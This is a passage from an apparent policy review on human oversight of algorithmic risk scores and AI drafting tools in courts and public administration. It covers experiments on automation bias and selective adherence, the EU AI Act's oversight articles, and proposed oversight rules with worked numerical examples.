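Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which people played members of a Dutch school board. The board had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told about half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

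The teacher with the lowest score always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while another teacher had a negative one. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher therefore followed the score over the written evaluations. If people trust machines more than experts, more of them should dismiss that teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

The first two experiments used members of the public, which is somewhat realistic because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants. The table shows the share of participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

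| | Study 1: citizens, February 2020 | Study 2: citizens, March 2020 | Study 3: civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Dutch name | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Moroccan name | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

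None of the three experiments found automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often. The two citizen samples together were large enough to detect a difference of roughly 5 percentage points, so a smaller preference for algorithms could have gone unnoticed.

This test is narrower than asking whether people rely on algorithms too much, since someone could rely too much on both algorithms and experts. Few participants deferred to either. In the two citizen studies combined, 11.1% of the people who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. Almost as many, 9.0%, dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so the score can't have had much influence.

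The design may be part of the reason. The contradicting evidence was in the same table as the score, so participants could hardly miss it. Automation bias also includes failing to look for such evidence, which judges and police officers often have to find themselves.

### Stereotypes and the childcare benefits scandal

To test selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. One version used a typical Dutch surname, and the other used El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. They analyzed only participants of Dutch descent. In study 2, citizens dismissed the teacher more often under the Moroccan name (12.3%) than under the Dutch name (8.6%).

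That result fits selective adherence, but it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which ignores any effect in the other direction. Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the gap was only 1 percentage point. The researchers had expected a larger gap with the algorithm, because its apparent neutrality might make people feel free to act on their prejudices. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but it does not support that idea.

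Another problem is that the teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score. The same gap would appear if participants would have dismissed this teacher whatever the score. The Virginia sentencing records have the same ambiguity. A cleaner test would include a teacher with a Moroccan name and a high score.

Civil servants in study 3, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Between the two studies, the Netherlands went through the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that took nationality as an input to flag benefit applications for closer checks. Employees then reviewed the flagged applications by hand and could ask for more information. The authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary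 report came out in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, a few weeks before study 3.

We may learn more about the assistive label from the scandal than from the experiment. Officials reviewed the cases the system flagged, but their review did not stop the discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. It's less clear how much the flags swayed the officials, who might have treated these families unfairly even without them.

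Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants shrank to 6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that chance could explain. This is decent evidence that the scandal caused the distrust of algorithms, but weaker evidence about why the ethnic gap reversed.

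Civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially since a panel with links to the government had invited them. Professional training may also explain the result, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other research has found discrimination among trained officials. The civil servants were also older than the citizens and mostly men. If the result of study 2 was partly due to chance, the reversal to be explained is smaller. Choosing between these explanations would have required testing a similar group of civil servants before the scandal.

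### Unequal use of bail scores

Bail experiments more closely resemble the decisions courts make. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew how each case turned out. Some participants also saw a risk score.

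Seeing the score improved participants' predictions, but they still did worse than the tool alone. For defendants who committed no misconduct, participants wrongly predicted misconduct 17.7% of the time without the score and 14.8% with it, compared with 10.1% for the tool. Only about a quarter of the participants who saw the score outperformed it. Participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their cases, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. People with so little sense of when the tool is right are unlikely to improve on its predictions.

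To compare the score's effect across defendants, Green and Chen calculated its influence on each prediction:

influence = (prediction with score − prediction without score) / (score − prediction without score)

If people predict a 30% risk without the score, and people who see a score of 50% predict 40%, the score's influence is 0.5. The average influence was 0.61, so on average participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

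When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, it had the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (0.68 against 0.54). The difference was smaller in absolute terms, since these higher scores raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the tool did when the defendant was Black (30.0% of predictions against 22.0%).

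Stereotypes may not explain all of this. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted, and Black defendants had more of these on average. Someone who counts a criminal record twice in this way can widen a racial gap even while treating defendants with the same record alike. After Green and Chen controlled for such facts, race was not clearly associated with going above the score, but it was still associated with how much high scores influenced participants.

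An influence of 0.61 seems hard to reconcile with another bail experiment from 2019, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in that experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that telling participants how accurate the algorithm was, or paying them for correct answers, made no significant difference.

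The two figures measure different things because the 7% is a share of all cases, including those where the person already agreed with the algorithm. If participants first disagreed with it in a third of cases, changing their answers in 7% of all cases would mean a reliance of about 21%, close to the rough estimates for Kentucky and Dane County. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, which would not have affected Green and Chen's participants because they gave only one.

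### Scores and the weight of risk

A score might also change how much weight people give to risk, separately from how high they think the risk is. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 people recruited online. Some predicted defendants' risk, and others decided whether to detain the same defendants. In each group, some people saw a score and some did not. The researchers kept the two tasks separate because asking people to estimate risk first would have made all of them think about it.

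They then estimated how the chance of detention rises with r, the average risk that people perceived in a defendant, in units of 10 percentage points:

log-odds of detention without the score = −2.74 + 0.60·r

log-odds of detention with the score = −3.88 + 0.87·r

Below a perceived risk of about 42%, where the lines cross, people who saw the score were more lenient at the same perceived risk, and above it they were stricter. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of detention was about 6 points lower with the score, and at 60% it was about 9 points higher. The printout had a similar pattern of effects on the judge in Dane County. In Green and Chen's simulations, this change in how people used risk lowered detention rates for both races but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

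Other participants considered government loans for home improvements. Seeing the score lowered their average prediction of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet rejections stayed at 22% to 23%. If participants had responded to risk as they did without the score, rejections would have fallen to about 15%. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more cautious, which canceled the benefit of their better predictions.

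The loan result has another possible explanation. People who rarely think in percentages might call an applicant a 40% risk before seeing any scores and a 25% risk afterwards, while feeling the same about the applicant. Their estimates would then change without affecting their decisions, even though they were no more cautious than before.

The bail result has a similar weakness. Without a score, people may disagree widely about the same defendant's risk, and using their average estimate makes decisions look less sensitive to risk than they are. A score that brings estimates closer together would make decisions look more sensitive even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out another explanation, that the scores simply made people more confident, but this does not address the problem with averaging.

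The evidence that scores change how much weight people give to risk is therefore only suggestive. The loan experiment provides stronger evidence that better predictions don't necessarily change decisions. Participants also seemed unaware of any change in how they weighed risk. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

### Experiments with judges and other professionals

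Few experiments on risk scores have used real judges. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan 2020, as described in Green and Chen 2021). Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one.

This looks like selective adherence, and it shows that judicial experience doesn't prevent unequal use of advice. But as Green and Chen point out, it can't show why the decisions changed. The judges may have given risk more weight, or the assessment may have changed how risky they thought each defendant was.

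In a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose people to hire or lend to. Some decided without AI. Others had advice from either a "generic" system built for accuracy, which favored men and Germans, or a "fair" system built to protect against bias by gender and nationality. The researchers trained both systems on data from about 500 people whose effort and trustworthiness they had measured in a laboratory.

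Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The generic system pushed their choices against women and Italians. The fair system reduced gender bias, but participants still overrode it in ways that matched their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

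That conclusion is reasonable, but equal adherence does not mean that the professionals approved of discrimination. A single recommendation to hire a man looks the same whether it comes from a fair system or a biased one. The bias shows only across many recommendations, so someone who reviews them one at a time is unlikely to notice it. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their employer's interests above fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

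### Why laboratory and court results can differ

Green and Chen (2021) argue that experiments with laypeople can provide a useful early warning, because judges share many of the same biases and some laboratory findings on race resemble those from courts. But they cite research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did, and a study in which judges resisted tools that seemed to replace or monitor them. Lay participants may therefore follow scores more readily than judges would.

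Accountability could instead make judges defer to risk scores more than experimental participants do. Participants in the 2019 bail experiment risked losing only a bonus of up to $2. If judges defer partly to avoid blame, as the liability theory suggests, experiments leave out one of their main reasons for deferring.

Feedback also differs between the laboratory and the courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a laboratory study in which laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well, and they attribute this largely to the immediate feedback participants received. People did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. Judges' feedback is slow and incomplete, so they have few chances to learn when to trust a tool.

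Experiments also simplify the cases. Participants usually get a few relevant facts in a fixed format, while judges have to consider police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. This extra information gives judges more reasons, both good and bad, to disagree with a score.

The results may also depend on the tool. Green and Chen's participants saw percentages without a recommendation, so their experiments can't show how people respond to an explicit suggestion to release someone. The Dutch participants saw a fictional score with no track record. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that automation bias is common in aviation and health care because people there use reliable automation every day, and that officials may defer more as they gain experience with good tools.

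### Whether courts show over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", and that this should ease fears of automation bias in courts. They point out that judges override advice often, that the Dane County trial found no significant change in errors, and that the effect of Virginia's tool faded.

Judges don't simply do what a tool recommends. For most judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, relying on the tool too little was a worse mistake than relying on it too much.

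But judges can override often and still defer a good deal, as they did in Kentucky. The review does not list Albright's study of that state's reform.

Over-reliance also means following wrong advice, and an override rate doesn't show how often judges do that. The Dane County trial did measure errors, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Bushway, Owens and Piehl tested this more directly and found that miscalculated sentencing recommendations changed some sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this work as evidence that numbers can anchor judges, but list it under research on human judges rather than research on judges who use tools. The recommendations came from a worksheet, but Public Safety Assessment scores can also be calculated on one.

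The fading effect in Virginia is evidence against growing complacency there, but the effect might not fade with a more accurate tool. The evidence indicates that judges do not follow risk scores blindly, but researchers have rarely measured how often judges follow wrong scores.

### Written advice from language models

The review also leaves out document-generating tools, which judges have started to use. Rodriguez (2026), an American judge, describes testing generative AI in chambers for summarizing evidence, drafting factual findings and reviewing work.

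The largest experiment so far took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first group got access to JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got access and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

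Targeted training greatly increased use. According to *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), judges with targeted training sent an average of 212 prompts, compared with 25 for judges with access and general training. The targeted group also shifted away from open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot, and toward tasks such as improving or summarizing text.

Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, an estimated 1,848 more a year (6.3%) at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, compare judgments the same judges wrote before and after the training, and it picked the later one 59% of the time. The model might favor writing that another language model helped to produce, but two Pakistani lawyers who reviewed 90 of the pairs agreed with its choices 70.6% of the time,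 nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

These results are encouraging about productivity but provide little evidence about deference. Opinions by judges with access to the tool contained more text that looked AI-generated, so the tool's wording probably reached some rulings. This does not show whether the tool changed who won or whether judges caught its mistakes. Appeals are a weak check because a losing party may not notice an error or may be unable to afford an appeal.

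Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the judge in a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were influenced by sympathy. This suggests that judges and models may differ on mercy as well as facts. The experiment doesn't show what a judge would do after reading the model's opinion.

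Written advice could affect judges differently from a score. A score of 5 out of 6 leaves the judge to work out what to do and why. A draft ruling proposes a decision and supplies the reasons the judge would otherwise have to write, so accepting it takes less effort than acting on a score. A rule like the one in Loomis, which requires judges to name independent factors behind a sentence, would be a weaker safeguard if the same system suggested both the sentence and the factors.

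A draft also includes some facts and omits others. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, argues that every ruling rests on many small judgments about framing and assumptions, and that poorly designed AI can hide them. A judge might correct every sentence in a draft and still miss a fact that it omits. Adherence would also be harder to measure, because the amount of text a judge changes doesn't show whether the judge kept the draft's outcome.

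Written reasons give a judge something to check. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for cases in which companies that buy old debts ask a court to rule against people who haven't responded to the lawsuit. The researchers tested an early version with law students. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends a finding on whether the company has met it and quotes the relevant part of the filings. A court employee can compare the quotation with the original, which is impossible with an unexplained number. Quotations would help less in finding evidence that the assistant had overlooked.

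These ideas about persuasion, effort and framing are plausible but mostly guesses. The Dutch experiments offer a hint, since about 80% of citizens set aside the numerical score and dismissed the teacher with the worst *written* evaluation. But a human officer had supposedly written that evaluation, and the researchers weren't comparing words with numbers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong AI advice about equally often with and without an explanation, which suggests that explanations don't always make advice more persuasive or easier to check.

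A direct test would give judges the same wrong recommendation either as a score or as a reasoned draft, and count how often they catch the error. It would also need cases with correct advice, because judges who distrust every draft would catch the errors too.

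## What oversight rules can require, and what the evidence says about each

Besides requiring a human in the loop, a law can regulate what that person sees and when, what they must write down, and who checks their decisions afterwards. The EU AI Act mostly states what oversight should achieve and leaves the methods to companies and agencies. Researchers have tested some methods, though rarely with judges.

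### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build safeguards into a system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, such as a court. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

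- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system.

The point about automation bias applies especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which tend to be called assistive. The article requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for risk scores. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control.

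The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. "Support" could include enough time to review each case, but the article sets no minimum.

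Article 14 does not mention selective adherence, which even a judge who is well aware of automation bias could show. It does aim to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, so a regulator could interpret it as requiring steps to prevent selective adherence. But nothing on its list involves comparing a reviewer's decisions across groups, so Virginia's judges could have met every item and still produced the racial gap in leniency.

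### A duty to be aware of bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had cited experiments in which AI meant for a supporting role gained more autonomy than its designers intended, but the final Act does not explain why it names only automation bias.

A duty about awareness is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by printing a notice about automation bias, since the article requires *effective* oversight. But to fine a provider, a regulator would then have to show that the notice failed. One wrong decision is weak evidence of that, because a judge may have agreed with a bad score for independent reasons. Rerunning the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive.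 Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators to rely on experts who review the working conditions, for example by using time stamps to check how long each decision took.

Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring system will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the highest group's. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that in court cases, nothing outside the legal procedure can establish that a decision was correct. That is true of how severe a sentence should be, but it is too strong for predictions, because courts can observe whether released defendants return. Angelova and colleagues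 used such records to measure bail judges' errors.

Article 14 also places the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. A software company can't, for example, give a judge more than five minutes for a hearing. Laux and Ruschemeier think that Articles 14 and 26, read together, make deployers share the duty, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

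Providers who fear a fine could also design systems that cast doubt on every output, which would lead people to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the law may aim to protect human autonomy by treating wrongly rejecting AI as less serious than wrongly following it. That preference would have a real drawback in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges' overrides made predictions worse.

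They propose that the technical standards under the Act require providers and deployers to follow current research on human–AI interaction, including research on biases the Act does not name. The most demanding version would test each oversight arrangement before use. A less demanding version would be a checklist, verified by psychologists, that could include selective adherence. Some national guidance already exists, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

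### Whether oversight rules legitimize weak tools

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms well, which the evidence does not support. They also make faulty tools seem acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the tool or taking responsibility for the harm it does.

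Spain's VioGén system is a good example of the second flaw. An officer confirms each score, so a law on audits does not cover the software.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and democratic approval before the agency could adopt the tool. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, makes a similar case against Article 14. It argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more. It also says Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, which is overstated because Article 14 mentions automation bias, though it offers no solution.

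Some people do oversee algorithms well, including the Dane County judge and about a tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges. These cases show that good oversight is possible, but Green's demand for evidence still applies because an agency can't assume that its own staff will oversee algorithms well.

Another reply is that human oversight need not be the only safeguard. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief from the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), likewise treats human oversight as one of several accountability practices. It recommends that humans be involved in individual decisions and that the people affected have a say in decisions about AI. These recommendations are compatible with much of Green's proposal but give human review of individual decisions a larger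 role.

Institutional review can also fail. In Pennsylvania, public criticism weakened a tool so much that judges ignored it. Public approval can't guarantee a fair tool either, since voters may want harsher treatment of unpopular groups. Good evidence also takes time. The final report on the Dane County trial came out about seven years after the trial began. Requiring a similar trial before every adoption would delay good tools along with bad ones, although short laboratory tests could screen out some of the worst designs.

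### Written warnings

Since Loomis, Wisconsin has required warnings meant to stop judges from trusting a score too much. When the ruling came out, the law professor Danielle Citron doubted that they would work. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes her as saying that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction."

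Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings in an experiment. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of research institutes, 878 Americans with jury experience considered 50 past cases whose outcomes were known. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the chance of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer language and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference.

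The participants weren't judges, who may already know that such tools have limits or may take a supreme court's warning more seriously. But the result makes sense, because a general warning does not identify which scores are wrong. Warnings are easy to add, and their main danger is that courts may treat them as a working safeguard. A warning about a particular case, such as "this score does not count the pending charge", might do more, but someone would have to find the omission first.

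### Deciding before seeing the advice

A court could require judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score. This is meant to reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number or suggestion one sees. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two earlier studies, one on medical images, in which people followed advice more when they saw it at the start than when they gave their own judgment first.

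Following advice less often improves decisions only if the person tends to reject the advice that is wrong. Deciding before seeing the risk score should therefore help a judge who is good at spotting errors. It could lead to worse decisions if the judge's overrides are no better than random, because a judge who has already written "detain" may be reluctant to change it.

Even if the rule didn't improve decisions, it would record what the judge would have done without the advice, so researchers could measure reliance directly. In a case like Loomis, an appeals court could check that record to see whether the score had changed the sentence, instead of relying on the trial judge's later account.

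Defense lawyers would use that record to appeal when a score turned probation into prison, so some judges might refuse to change their minds or write a first decision that matches the score they expect. The judge in Dane County said he got better at guessing the tool's results. Writing two decisions would also take time in a five-minute hearing, so a court might do it for only a random sample of cases, which would be enough to measure reliance.

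### When departing from advice is costly

Other rules work by changing what a judge risks by disagreeing. McLaughlin and Spiess model such a judge mathematically. Let c₁ be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the harm of releasing someone who then commits misconduct. A judge who cares only about these harms releases a defendant if

chance of misconduct ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

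Now suppose the judge also suffers a personal cost from making a mistake *against* the recommendation. Call it Δ₂ if the tool advised detention and the released person commits misconduct, and Δ₁ if the tool advised release and the judge needlessly detained someone. The highest risk at which the judge releases someone becomes

when the tool advises detention: c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂)

when the tool advises release: (c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁)

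The extra cost may come from audits, lawsuits or bad publicity, but it may also be psychological. According to *prospect theory*, people judge results against a reference point and weigh losses more than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommendation sets that reference point, the formulas above follow. For example, if losses weigh twice as much as gains, then Δ₁ = c₁ and Δ₂ = c₂.

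With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, a judge who has no recommendation releases people with up to a 25% chance of misconduct. If losses from errors made against the tool's advice count double, the limit falls to 14% when the tool advises detention and rises to 40% when it advises release. If it advises detention, a defendant whom the judge considers a 20% risk, after taking that advice into account, would be jailed only because of the doubling.

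Judges who are reluctant to disagree with a tool follow its advice more often, but they ignore some of what they know about the case. In the model, greater reluctance never improves decisions and usually makes them worse. In extreme cases, judges make worse decisions with the advice than without it. For example, if a judge alone would be right 90% of the time and the tool 70% of the time, a judge too afraid to ever disagree would be wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%.

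The model assumes that the judge and the designer otherwise agree on how bad each error is. If they don't, McLaughlin and Spiess note, judges' reluctance to go against the recommendation may help by moving their decisions toward the designer's preferences. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to be more lenient than they had been, so this reluctance was useful to it. Whether the reluctance is a flaw therefore depends partly on whether the legislature or the judge should decide how to weigh jailing people against the risk of releasing them.

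### Reasons for departures and acceptances

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for refusing the lenient recommendation but not for accepting it. Rules like this target careless or biased overrides. They also make agreement the easier choice, so they can encourage the automatic approval that oversight is supposed to prevent.

In a variant of the model, a judge who overrides the tool must write a reason, which takes effort d whether or not the decision turns out to be wrong. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and d = 0.4, the limit for release falls from 25% to 15% when the tool advises detention, and rises to 35% when it advises release. If d exceeds 1, the judge would jail a defendant on the tool's advice even when certain that the person would behave well. If accepting the advice requires an equally demanding reason, the effort is the same either way and the limit returns to 25%.

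Researchers don't seem to have compared the two rules directly in court. Convenience may have affected the Kentucky results, but Albright did not isolate its effect. It's also unclear how much can be learned from written reasons, because the judges Esthappan interviewed cited scores selectively.

Requiring reasons for every acceptance would also take a lot of time. If a judge agrees with the tool in 85 of 100 five-minute hearings and spends one minute explaining each agreement, the workload grows by 17%. Many of the explanations would soon become a stock phrase. A court could instead require reasons for every departure and for a random sample of acceptances, chosen after the decision. This would take less time and keep some pressure on judges to think before accepting, but disagreeing with the tool would still take more work than agreeing.

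### A score without a recommendation

A rule can require that judges see only the risk score, without a recommendation. This would address the influence that Albright found recommendations had on judges in Kentucky. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation gives no new information to a judge who already sees the full risk estimate, so it can only distort the decision.

Even without a suggested action, people can treat a high score as a recommendation, like a doctor who takes a high risk as advice to order a test. Green and Chen describe a small experiment in which 83 law students made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. More than 100 civil rights and social justice groups have objected that emphasizing risk will make judges harsher, and removing the suggested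 action would not answer that objection. The Dane County judge said he focused more on the scores than on the recommendation, so leaving the recommendation out might have changed little there.

Removing recommendations makes decisions less consistent, because a recommendation applies one public cut-off to everyone, while judges who see only a score each choose their own. A legislature that wants fewer people in jail would also lose a tool that worked in Kentucky, at least for a while. Removing recommendations therefore makes more sense when the purpose is to inform judges than when it is to change their policy.

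### Advice only when it is likely to help

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two other ways to reduce the distortion. If judges are too afraid to release people against the tool's advice, the tool can recommend detention less often. It can also give no recommendation in cases where its advice is least useful.

In a simple example from their paper, the judge has one clue about a defendant and the tool uses another. Each clue is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the defendant will commit misconduct if the two add up to at least 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the shares of wrong decisions are as follows.

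| When the tool gives advice | Judge with no fear of blame | Judge who never dares to release against advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Always, advising detention for the riskiest half | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Always, with the best cut-off for that judge | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Except in middling cases, with the best cut-offs | 8.3% | 10.0% |

Fear of blame halves the benefit of the standard advice. For a judge who fears blame, the best tool advises detention for only the riskiest fifth of defendants, advises release for the safest two-fifths, and gives no advice on the rest. Compared with the best tool that always advises one or the other, the option of giving no advice reduces error by 6.7 points for this judge and 4.2 points for a judge who doesn't fear blame.

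Some of that gain arises because judges can infer from the tool's silence that a case is middling. Hiding a numerical score, by contrast, removes information. A fearless judge would do worse without the score, and a fearful one would do better only if the reduced distortion outweighs the lost information. The tool's silence must also not expose judges to blame. If newspapers report that "the computer refused to clear" a released defendant, judges may treat silence as advice to detain.

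Experiments outside the courts support the general idea. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reported a large experiment in which people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only where it was likely to help than when it advised them every time. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked online participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. This is uncommon, since an earlier review cited in the paper found that people with an algorithm did best in only 16 of the 53 articles that compared them with people alone and the algorithm alone.

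A court would need to know which kinds of cases its judges get wrong without advice, and the selection problem makes that hard to learn. The New York study by Rambachan and Ludwig found no systematic mistakes in the middle of the risk range, which gives some support to withholding advice in those cases. But those defendants would still face judges of very uneven skill, and a defendant who might have received a helpful recommendation to release would get none.

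### Auditing overrides

None of these rules shows whether a particular court treats people equally or catches errors. Finding out requires comparing many decisions. An audit can compare them by group to look for selective adherence, by outcome to see whether overrides remove errors, and by reviewer because judges differ in skill.

The AI Act provides some of the material, but the logs it requires are those the system generates and may not include the judge's decision, the judge's reasons or the defendant's race. The six-month minimum for keeping them may also be too short to learn whether someone reoffends. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the recent amendments widen the legal basis under the GDPR for processing data to detect bias. This may not help criminal courts much, because a separate directive governs most of their data.

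Consider a hypothetical audit of 400 defendants, 200 white and 200 Black, who all have the same high score. Judges overrode the score to be lenient toward 80 of the white defendants (40%) and 50 of the Black defendants (25%), a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

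The plausible range for the gap is about 6 to 24 points. If judges were equally lenient toward both groups, a gap this large in either direction would appear in roughly one audit in 700. Chance is a poor explanation, so the court has good reason to investigate.

But the gap doesn't prove that any judge treats Black and white defendants differently. As in Kentucky, it could come from differences between courtrooms.

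| | White defendants shown leniency | Black defendants shown leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Courtroom B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 35 of 175 (20%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

If each judge is equally lenient toward both groups, but most Black defendants come before the stricter judge, the court system as a whole still treats the groups unequally.

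The gap does not prove selective adherence either. Suppose that without the score, the judges would have been lenient toward 60% of the white defendants and 45% of the Black defendants. Then the score reduced leniency by 20 percentage points for both groups, and the gap already existed. But if the judges would have been lenient toward 40% of each group, the score affected only Black defendants, as selective adherence would predict. The audit results would be the same in both cases, but a record of each judge's decision before seeing the score would distinguish them.

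Defendants with the same score may also differ in legally relevant ways, such as the strength of the evidence or the harm to a victim. And if Black defendants with this score reoffend less often than white defendants with the same score, even equal leniency would be too strict toward Black defendants.

Comparing outcomes can help, but it requires more data. Suppose 24 of the 80 white defendants who received leniency reoffend (30%), compared with 9 of the 50 Black defendants (18%). Judges may have required Black defendants to be lower risk before granting them leniency. But the standard error of this 12-point difference is about 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would not prove that judges used different standards, because group averages can differ when judges apply the same standard to everyone. The selection problem also remains for defendants who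 were denied leniency.

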